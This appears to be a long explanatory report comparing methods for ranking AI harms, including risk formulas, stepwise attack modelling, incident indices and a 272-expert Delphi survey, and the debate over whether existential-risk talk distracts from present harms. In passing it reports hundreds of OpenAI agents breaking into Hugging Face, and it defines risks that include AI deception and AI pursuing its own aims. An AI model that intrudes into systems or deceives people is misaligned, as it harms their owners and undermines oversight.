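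Neglectedness matters because extra money usually does less good as a field grows and people complete the easiest projects. But some projects achieve little until they reach a certain size. An office with one auditor might not be able to inspect any hiring software properly, while an office with ten could inspect most of it. The first few pounds then do less good than later ones, so a small donation to a neglected problem does less good than the formula suggests.

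Tractability is often the hardest figure to estimate. Researchers can check whether funding better hiring software helped by counting unfair rejections before and after. But if they spend extra money on preventing an attack and none occurs that year, they can't tell whether the money prevented one, because a year without an attack was already 99% likely.

The formula also does not account for who caused a harm. A state whose software wrongly refuses pensions owes those claimants a remedy even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. The method therefore suits a donor or a ministry with uncommitted money better than an organisation that must remedy its own mistakes.

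### Where the rankings differ

The 1% chance of an attack is the least certain figure in the example. The table shows each ranking if the true chance is ten times smaller or larger.

| Yearly chance of attack | Matrix, multiplying the scores | UN criteria | Importance, tractability and neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Chatbots and rejections tie; attack last | Attack, chatbots, rejections | Rejections, chatbots, attack |
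| 1% | All three tie | Attack, chatbots, rejections | Rejections, chatbots, attack |
| 10% | Attack first; chatbots and rejections tie | Attack, chatbots, rejections | Rejections, attack, chatbots |

As the attack's yearly chance rises from 0.1% to 10%, its expected toll rises from 10 deaths a year to 1,000. That takes it from a fifth of the chatbots' toll to 20 times as much, and it exceeds their toll once the yearly chance is above 0.5%. The attack's score in the matrix rises only from 5 to 20, although its expected toll grows a hundredfold.

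The order under the UN criteria doesn't change, because the official has ranked the harms by severity alone. This protects the ranking from errors in estimating likelihood, but it also prevents accurate estimates from improving it. Applied strictly, this approach would put almost any imaginable massacre above deaths that are already happening. In practice, the official would have to decide when a possible harm is too unlikely to come first, and the criteria don't give a cut-off.

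When the harms are ranked by importance, tractability and neglectedness, the attack stays last if its probability is 0.1% and rises only to second place if it is 10%. A tenfold error in the probability changes the value of preventing the attack tenfold, from 0.1 deaths avoided per £1 million to 0.01 or 1. But the values for the attack and the rejections already differed by a factor of 40, mostly because of the assumptions about existing spending and tractability. Here, the official would learn more by checking those assumptions than by refining the 1% estimate.

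The UN criteria and the funding formula rank the harms differently for two reasons. First, the UN criteria count the 10,000 possible deaths almost in full, while the formula counts only 1% of them and then adjusts for how few the money would prevent. Second, the formula allows 2,000 rejections to add up to a death, while the UN criteria rank the rejections last because they are less grave. Both rankings are valid because they serve different purposes. The UN criteria show what a responsible organisation should worry about most, and the formula shows where the next £1 million would do most good.

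### Models that split a scenario into steps

The official still needs some basis for the 1%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, offer a way to build up such a figure from smaller ones. They define risk as the frequency with which a chain of events starts, multiplied by the probability that the whole chain happens, multiplied by the resulting harm. Their method has six steps:

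1. Choose representative scenarios, according to who might attack, what they might target and how.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence of what AI adds, such as a model's scores on hacking tests.
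5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each figure.
6. Combine the estimates into a range of possible results.

For instance, the invented attack might involve ten groups, each making one attempt every two years, or five attempts a year in total. An attempt has to get through four stages, with chances of success of 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

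5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01,

which is where the 1% comes from. If a new AI system doubled the chance of success at each of the first two stages, the yearly figure would rise to 4% and the expected deaths to 400.

Errors in these estimates also multiply. If the experts overestimated the chance at each of the four stages by a factor of 1.8, the result would be about ten times too high. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a most likely value and a range instead of a single number. A computer then picks values from the ranges thousands of times and records how often each result occurs. This allows statements such as "we are 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". A numerical forecast is also much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significant" damage. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and nothing changes, its makers know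 they need to review it.

The ranges don't correct for stages that depend on each other. Suppose experts think an AI system is equally likely to be good at two stages of an attack, with a 90% chance of success at each, or bad at both, with a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is then 50%. Treating the stages as independent gives a 25% chance of getting through both, but the correct figure is 41%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related, and estimating those relationships adds more uncertainty.

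Jackson and colleagues compare Murray's approach with one that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which others. The chance of escaping detection, for example, can depend on the attacker's skill and the victim's defences. The network represents this dependence properly, but the number of probabilities to estimate for a factor doubles with each yes-or-no condition it depends on, so ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations that each need a probability. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent the self-reinforcing effects in Kasirzadeh's accumulative view.

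Another difficulty is that modellers can study only some of the ways an attack could happen. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop therefore thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing between two defences against the same attack, but it is less suitable for comparing the attack with the chatbot deaths, because the official would be comparing part of one harm with a count meant to cover all of the other.

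Nobody can yet test estimates for catastrophes against outcomes, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by measuring in a controlled trial how much AI helps novices complete hacking tasks. They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might produce different estimates of the expected damage but the same ranking of two defences, and that shared ranking may matter more for setting priorities than the exact figures.

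For now, many of the numbers are expert judgements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the six steps to AI-assisted cybercrime. It uses a panel of human experts for one scenario and experiments with language models in place of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circular reasoning in using language models this way, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

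Murray and colleagues designed their method for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They do not claim it works for diffuse harms that develop through a series of effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Researchers with access to the data can count unfair rejections directly, and they can model an attack in stages, but neither approach suits a slow loss of trust in courts or elections. A ranking that includes only harms that researchers can quantify well would leave out some of the most important societal ones.

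### An index built from incident records

Incident databases seem to make some of these guesses unnecessary. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks categories of harm using records of past incidents. The method needs only an order of severity, from least to most, rather than a number for how severe each incident was. This is sensible, because people may agree that a broken leg is worse than a lost parcel without agreeing how many times worse.

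The researchers used 816 expert annotations, each of which records a type of harm and a group that suffered it. They put nine groups in order of severity: artists and other content creators, "subjects", businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the public sector, and finally the general public. For each category of harm, they then plotted the share of annotations belonging to each group and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area works out as

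index = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9.

Suppose a category has ten annotations, five for the general public (rank 9) and five for government (rank 8). The average rank is 8.5 and the index is 0.89. If all ten were for vulnerable groups (rank 7), the index would be 0.72. A thousand annotations for vulnerable groups would also give 0.72, because the index does not depend on the number of annotations.

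Political and economic harms ranked highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73 each. Financial and business harms ranked lowest, at 0.51, just below loss of autonomy at 0.53. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

That conclusion depends on treating harm to the general public as the most severe kind. The index measures who was harmed, not how badly. A child's death would have rank 7 if the annotator classed the child as vulnerable, while a misleading political advert aimed at everyone would have rank 9. Vei and colleagues describe their order as illustrative and invite users to choose their own. If a user reversed it, each score would become 1 minus its current value. Political and economic harms would then have the lowest score, 0.15, and financial harms the highest, 0.49.

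Vei and colleagues tested other orders of the groups. When they randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the ranking of harms hardly changed. But they also calculated that political and economic harms could score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on the order. So the ranking holds under small disagreements about which groups matter most but not under large ones, such as whether harm to the public outranks harm to vulnerable people.

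The data have further limits. Experts made all the annotations within four weeks in March and April 2024, so the results include nothing from the past two and a half years. Several experts could annotate the same incident, which gives some incidents more weight than others. The annotations cover both potential and actual harms. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers deleted annotations at random, and the highest and lowest categories kept their places even after they removed 80%, so the result doesn't depend on a few entries. But this test can't correct for harms missing from the database, because deleting entries at random leaves any bias in the original collection unchanged.

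## What experts judge most severe

Incident records can't cover disasters that have never happened, so some researchers ask experts to estimate the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In this study, a catastrophe can be a million deaths or a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

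### How the experts gave their answers

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of specialists ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. An expert might give 10 points to level 1, 20 to level 2, 30 to level 3, 25 to level 4 and 15 to level 5. That is a 15% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of

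(0.1 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.15.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

The levels cover ten kinds of harm, four of which are shown here in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
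|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Small breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
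| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level for any one kind of harm.

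### The five highest risks

These risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
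| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system pursuing its own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, but experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

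The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The risks are also ranked by average severity, not by the chance of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) wrongly presents the five as the risks with the highest probabilities. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and governance failure about 14%, both higher than false information.

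The experts also judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They considered the companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. This fits Smuha's view that the people harmed are often badly placed to do anything about it.

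### Where discrimination, privacy and overreliance rank

Discrimination and loss of privacy are outside the top five, and neither stays above 10% with mitigations. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 20th of the 24. The study doesn't show, however, that experts think societal harms are worse than individual ones.

One reason is that the top five are not all societal harms. Power centralisation clearly is one, but competitive dynamics are a cause of harm rather than a harm. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, tells Burnham that they are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". False information, as the study defines it, covers AI systems that accidentally mislead people into bad decisions about their health or money. Most of those harms are individual, and they become group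 or societal harms only in aggregate.

The scale also measures total harm, so harms that affect many people rate higher. De Brito's lost pension payments came to far less than $10,000, so they would be negligible on the financial scale. If a payment app wrongly took two euros from each of a million customers, the loss would be "substantial", the same level as an accident that killed 50 people. For discrimination, the top level is systemic oppression "at global scale", which no single country's hiring tools could reach. One expert put 70 points on substantial harm from discrimination, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe, while warning that entire groups could be shut out of housing or healthcare.

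Anyone who accepts full aggregation can use these rankings more or less as they are. But someone who thinks small losses to many people can't outweigh a grave loss to one would need to know whether a total comes from many small losses or a few grave ones, and the scores don't include that. The scale also doesn't favour every societal harm. It classes election interference as "minor", so the fake video of Catherine Connolly would have scored no more than 2 even if it had fooled many voters.

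The scale also has no rule for what baseline to measure harm against. An expert on AI that works less well for some groups gave the example of a formula for kidney function that makes some patients seem healthier than they are. These patients are then less likely to get a transplant, and the expert suggested that dozens to hundreds might die each year as a result. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover. The expert asked whether to count all the deaths or only those that the alternative would have prevented.

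### What counts as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues accept that the same level may not be equally bad in each column. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The amount of money matched with each death also varies by level. The catastrophic threshold is $100 billion or a million deaths, which works out to $100,000 per death. The amount is $10,000 per death at the top of the "severe" level and about $1 million at the top of "substantial".

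US regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a loss of $100 billion is no worse than 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold for a catastrophic risk requires only a hundredth of the harm that the death threshold does.

The description of the top financial level is also confusing. It begins with "economic collapse", but the threshold is $100 billion, only about 0.3% of yearly US economic output. An expert who went by the words would give a much lower probability than one who went by the number. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion after a trial run because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level.

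Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over five years, but the question didn't specify whether this meant harm from one event or a total. Some experts added up losses worldwide. One argued that scams cost about $10 billion a year in Australia alone, and doubted that any effort could keep the worldwide cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion in five years. This is a reasonable reading of the question, but the total comes from a huge number of separate frauds, which most people would not call a catastrophe.

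Axios reports a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The experts' figure is the chance of reaching the top level in any column, so readers can't tell from it how likely the experts thought a million deaths were.

### Why the probabilities can't be added up

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures for the 24 risks because the risks overlap. If two companies raced to release a model and criminals used it to attack power grids, the same damage could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

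The overall chance of a catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 describe the same possible disaster, the chance is 10%.

Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks this high intolerable. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 100 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people. That is alarming if the experts were thinking of deaths, but HSE's limit doesn't apply to financial losses, so the comparison is much weaker if many of them were thinking of money.

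### Who took part, and what forecasters think

To qualify, experts needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others signed up through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer, and more likely to have specialised in a risk they consider serious. Of those who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe.

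The experts also had no track record as forecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%. Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They may know more about the danger, or they may have spent so long thinking about it that it seems more likely to them.

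Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own panel's highest figure, 21.5%, is at least 60 times as large. But in the tournaments, a catastrophe meant the death of about 800 million people, and financial losses didn't count. Someone could consistently believe in a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths.

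Saeri and colleagues say their panel agrees with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and cite a question on the website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is only mild support, because estimates of 20% and 2% would also agree by that measure. The estimates from the panel and the 2022 tournament also came before some important events, since the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT and the panel's Delphi study ended months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

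### What the experts worry about

The study also asked all 272 experts which three of the 24 risks they were most concerned about causing harm over the next five years. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%);
- power centralisation (23.5%);
- disinformation and influence (22.1%);
- loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share a basic set of facts (21.6%);
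- dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

The experts had no consensus about which risk to worry about most. Even the most popular choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have got if they had chosen at random.

Overreliance came eighth on this list, although it was 20th for severity. This may be partly because different people answered, since only the 111 experts who knew about overreliance could estimate its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may also have been considering things that the scale misses. That is plausible, because none of the ten kinds of harm is psychological. A suicide would count as physical harm, but loneliness, lost skills and dependence on a chatbot don't clearly fit any of the ten.

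Some experts also seem to have considered how soon a harm would occur. One chose unequal performance across groups, loss of consensus reality and fraud because all three were already happening. Timing is a sensible basis for deciding what to worry about, but it doesn't show which risk could do the most damage.

### What the public worries about

Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024, and 1,013 US-based AI experts from August to October 2024, how concerned they were about several possible effects of AI. Among the experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information, as were 66% of the public. In both groups, 55% were that concerned about biased decisions. The groups differed much more on job losses. Only 25% of the experts were that concerned about them, compared with 56% of the public.

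These percentages can't be compared directly with the Delphi results. Pew respondents could say they were very concerned about everything on the list, while the Delphi experts could choose only three risks. Pew also didn't ask how much damage each effect would do, and a person may be very concerned about losing their own job without expecting a national disaster.

In June 2025 Pew asked another 5,023 US adults about AI's risks to society, and 57% rated them as high. When Pew asked these people to explain why in their own words, the most common answer, from about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. This is close to what the Delphi study calls overreliance, which the experts ranked near the bottom for severity. It may have come first here because people answering in their own words don't have to fit their worries into categories such as deaths or dollars.

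The two groups of experts also had different backgrounds. Pew mostly recruited authors and speakers from AI conferences, many of whom build the technology, and few of them were very concerned about jobs. The Delphi experts specialised in AI's harms and gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations.

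## Whether attention to large risks neglects people harmed now

People answering a survey can say they are very worried about every AI risk, but governments, charities and newspapers have limited time and money and must choose which risks to focus on. Since 2023, critics have argued that talk of human extinction leads these institutions to neglect people whom AI is already harming.

### How the dispute began

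In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (2023) that the harms from AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

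Two months later, researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It did not mention any harm that AI was already doing. The signatories included the pioneering AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kasirzadeh, who thinks smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe, also signed.

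A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to executives who signed and kept building, but a weaker one to the statement itself, because a danger ten years away is already urgent if preparing for it takes ten years.

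*Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature, objects to describing AI as an all-powerful machine on two grounds. The description encourages countries to compete for AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes other communities.

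### The critics' case

The argument from limited attention is that a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend that month on benefits software. In September 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch made a more careful version of this argument in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks matter, and that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory help each other. They think this is no longer possible when people rank harms by multiplying a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future lives, "because one framework is designed to override the other".

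Curran cites an estimate of 100 trillion future people. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation, so preventing almost any present injustice would count for less. Müller and Spielkamp add that the probabilities in such calculations are opinions collected from experts, and that the calculations leave out rights, which they think cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere. They also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations, for example, could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a serious threat, but there is no simple formula for calculating that risk.

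These are good objections to one way of calculating. They don't apply to everyone who worries about catastrophe, because someone can want protection from an AI-assisted attack for the sake of people alive today.

Critics also argue that AI companies benefit from attention to large risks. Müller and Spielkamp argue that companies can discuss superintelligence at no cost to themselves. If people can control it, profits continue, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A ruling against a discriminatory product, however, costs money this year. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to a larger future danger, which makes present ones look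 small and suggests that only the companies can manage the technology.

His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning and then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that the warning led to that push. Company interests also differ, and talk of extinction probably doesn't help every AI company. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, used the distraction argument himself and said that current problems deserved full attention.

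Critics continued to make this charge after 2023, including in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, where technology leaders replied that they were warning of an inevitable future and that safety was a top priority. Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

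Alex Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, a fortune-telling toy, and called the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy. Those claims are hard to maintain after hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the present harms they list, including wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, don't depend on how capable AI is. The argument about incentives doesn't either, because a company can profit from talking about a real danger.

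Finally, the people already harmed have the least say. De Brito, for example, was unlikely to be invited to a summit on AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the same complaint about whole regions, accusing wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". *AI and the falling sky* (2024), published in a medical ethics journal, objects to the conflict of interest when technology leaders run public debates about ethics, and asks for particular care for groups disadvantaged in the past. It still recommends taking existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

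### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues put the distraction argument into a form that people can test:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their proposals on future AI.
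2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, the paper examines whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the paper finds no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at the same time.

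Executives' money and position are enough to explain their prominence in the debate. Executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement too.

The evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future is mixed. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. The paper also argues that frightening people about future AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since voters might respond by demanding more regulation. Kayser-Bril's examples partly counter this argument, because a government can respond to fear by accepting voluntary promises instead of regulating.

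California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The UK's AI Safety Summit that year did emphasise existential risk, though an international meeting is a natural place to discuss a danger that would affect every country.

Premise 2 assumes that attention is fixed, so more attention to one harm means less for another. The paper questions this, citing an analysis by Erich Grunewald which found that searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became better known. It accepts that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about discrimination might spend money removing biased material from training data, which a developer worried about losing control of AI might consider useless for preventing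 that loss of control.

Nobody has shown the causal link that the argument needs, though it may still exist. The paper relies on prominent examples, mostly American ones from 2023 and 2024, and nobody can observe how many laws on discrimination would have passed without the extinction statement. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. But at least one early critic has changed his mind on similar evidence. Narayanan said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction, and that campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work.

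### Three experiments on public concern

The best direct test of this concern looks at public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Everyone in the first and third was American, and half of the 3,000 people in the second were British.

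The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not vary with the topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

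These are the effects of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

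Testing many hypotheses makes some results look significant by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this. After the correction, only the +0.28, the +0.25 and the first study's +0.18 were clearly significant. The headlines made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm.

The −0.42 result is the only one that supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the larger third study. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

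The experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias, but they are much weaker evidence about distraction in general. Participants could give every harm a high rating, so they never had to choose between them. The control group read nothing, so the experiments did not test what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about benefits software, as may happen in a newspaper. Participants also saw only five headlines on one afternoon, far less than years of coverage.

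Critics also say that talk of extinction diverts more than public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention or institutions' agendas. Voters may be as angry as ever about wrongful arrests while the officials who could investigate those arrests are busy with other work.

### Money and research

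The gap in philanthropic funding is large and growing. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Three other funders, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation, expected to raise their combined giving from $90 million to $700 million. Together, the four expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026.

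On the other side, ten American foundations have promised $500 million over five years for AI that serves people's interests, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). That is about $100 million a year, a seventeenth as much. The initiative's first round of grants, described in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*, included money for journalism that holds AI companies to account and for communities that want a say in AI standards.

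The comparison is rough because some safety money pays for audits or policy work that also helps people harmed now, some of the $500 million is for the arts and education, and neither figure includes government spending. The gap also doesn't show that safety work took money from other causes. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, who might never have given it to civil rights groups. Showing diversion would require finding donors who cut their funding for present harms as their safety funding rose, and the new $500 million suggests the opposite.

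The figures do support the complaint about who gets a say. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after a "shallow investigation" of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. There is also a newer conflict of interest. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If this money funds much of the future scrutiny of AI, that scrutiny will depend on the value of the companies being examined.

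Research has also grown unequally. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. They overtook ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, which is the closest these data come to suggesting that safety research displaced ethics research.

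Few of the safety papers deal with catastrophe. Most are about how models work inside, how to break their safeguards or how to train them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only eight safety papers mentioned race. Some of this contrast comes from Silva's definitions, which classed most work on bias as ethics from the start, but the count of papers mentioning race does not depend on them in the same way. Silva concludes that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or a bias depends on who is harmed. The small number of papers on catastrophe suggests that conferences also reward work that researchers can evaluate by measuring a model, without studying the people it affects.

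Open hostility between the two fields is rarer than one would expect from the public argument. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to rate how much papers in each field engaged with the other. Of more than 3,500 papers, 95.4% hardly engaged with the other field. Only 32 tried to discredit it, and 59 tried to bring the two together.

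It is harder to find out how companies divide their own budgets. Silva notes that most of the leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for extra safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, but not against discrimination. A company with no threshold for discrimination might still have a large team working on bias.

### The opposite worry

Some people fear that attention to present harms will crowd out preparation for future ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public debates about AI risk, records the argument that humanity responds only to immediate crises and so will respond to AI risk too late. A woman who has lost her pension can speak publicly about it, and the minister who restores it can take credit. But the people whom a safety rule saves from an attack never learn that they were in danger, so nobody thanks the minister for the rule.

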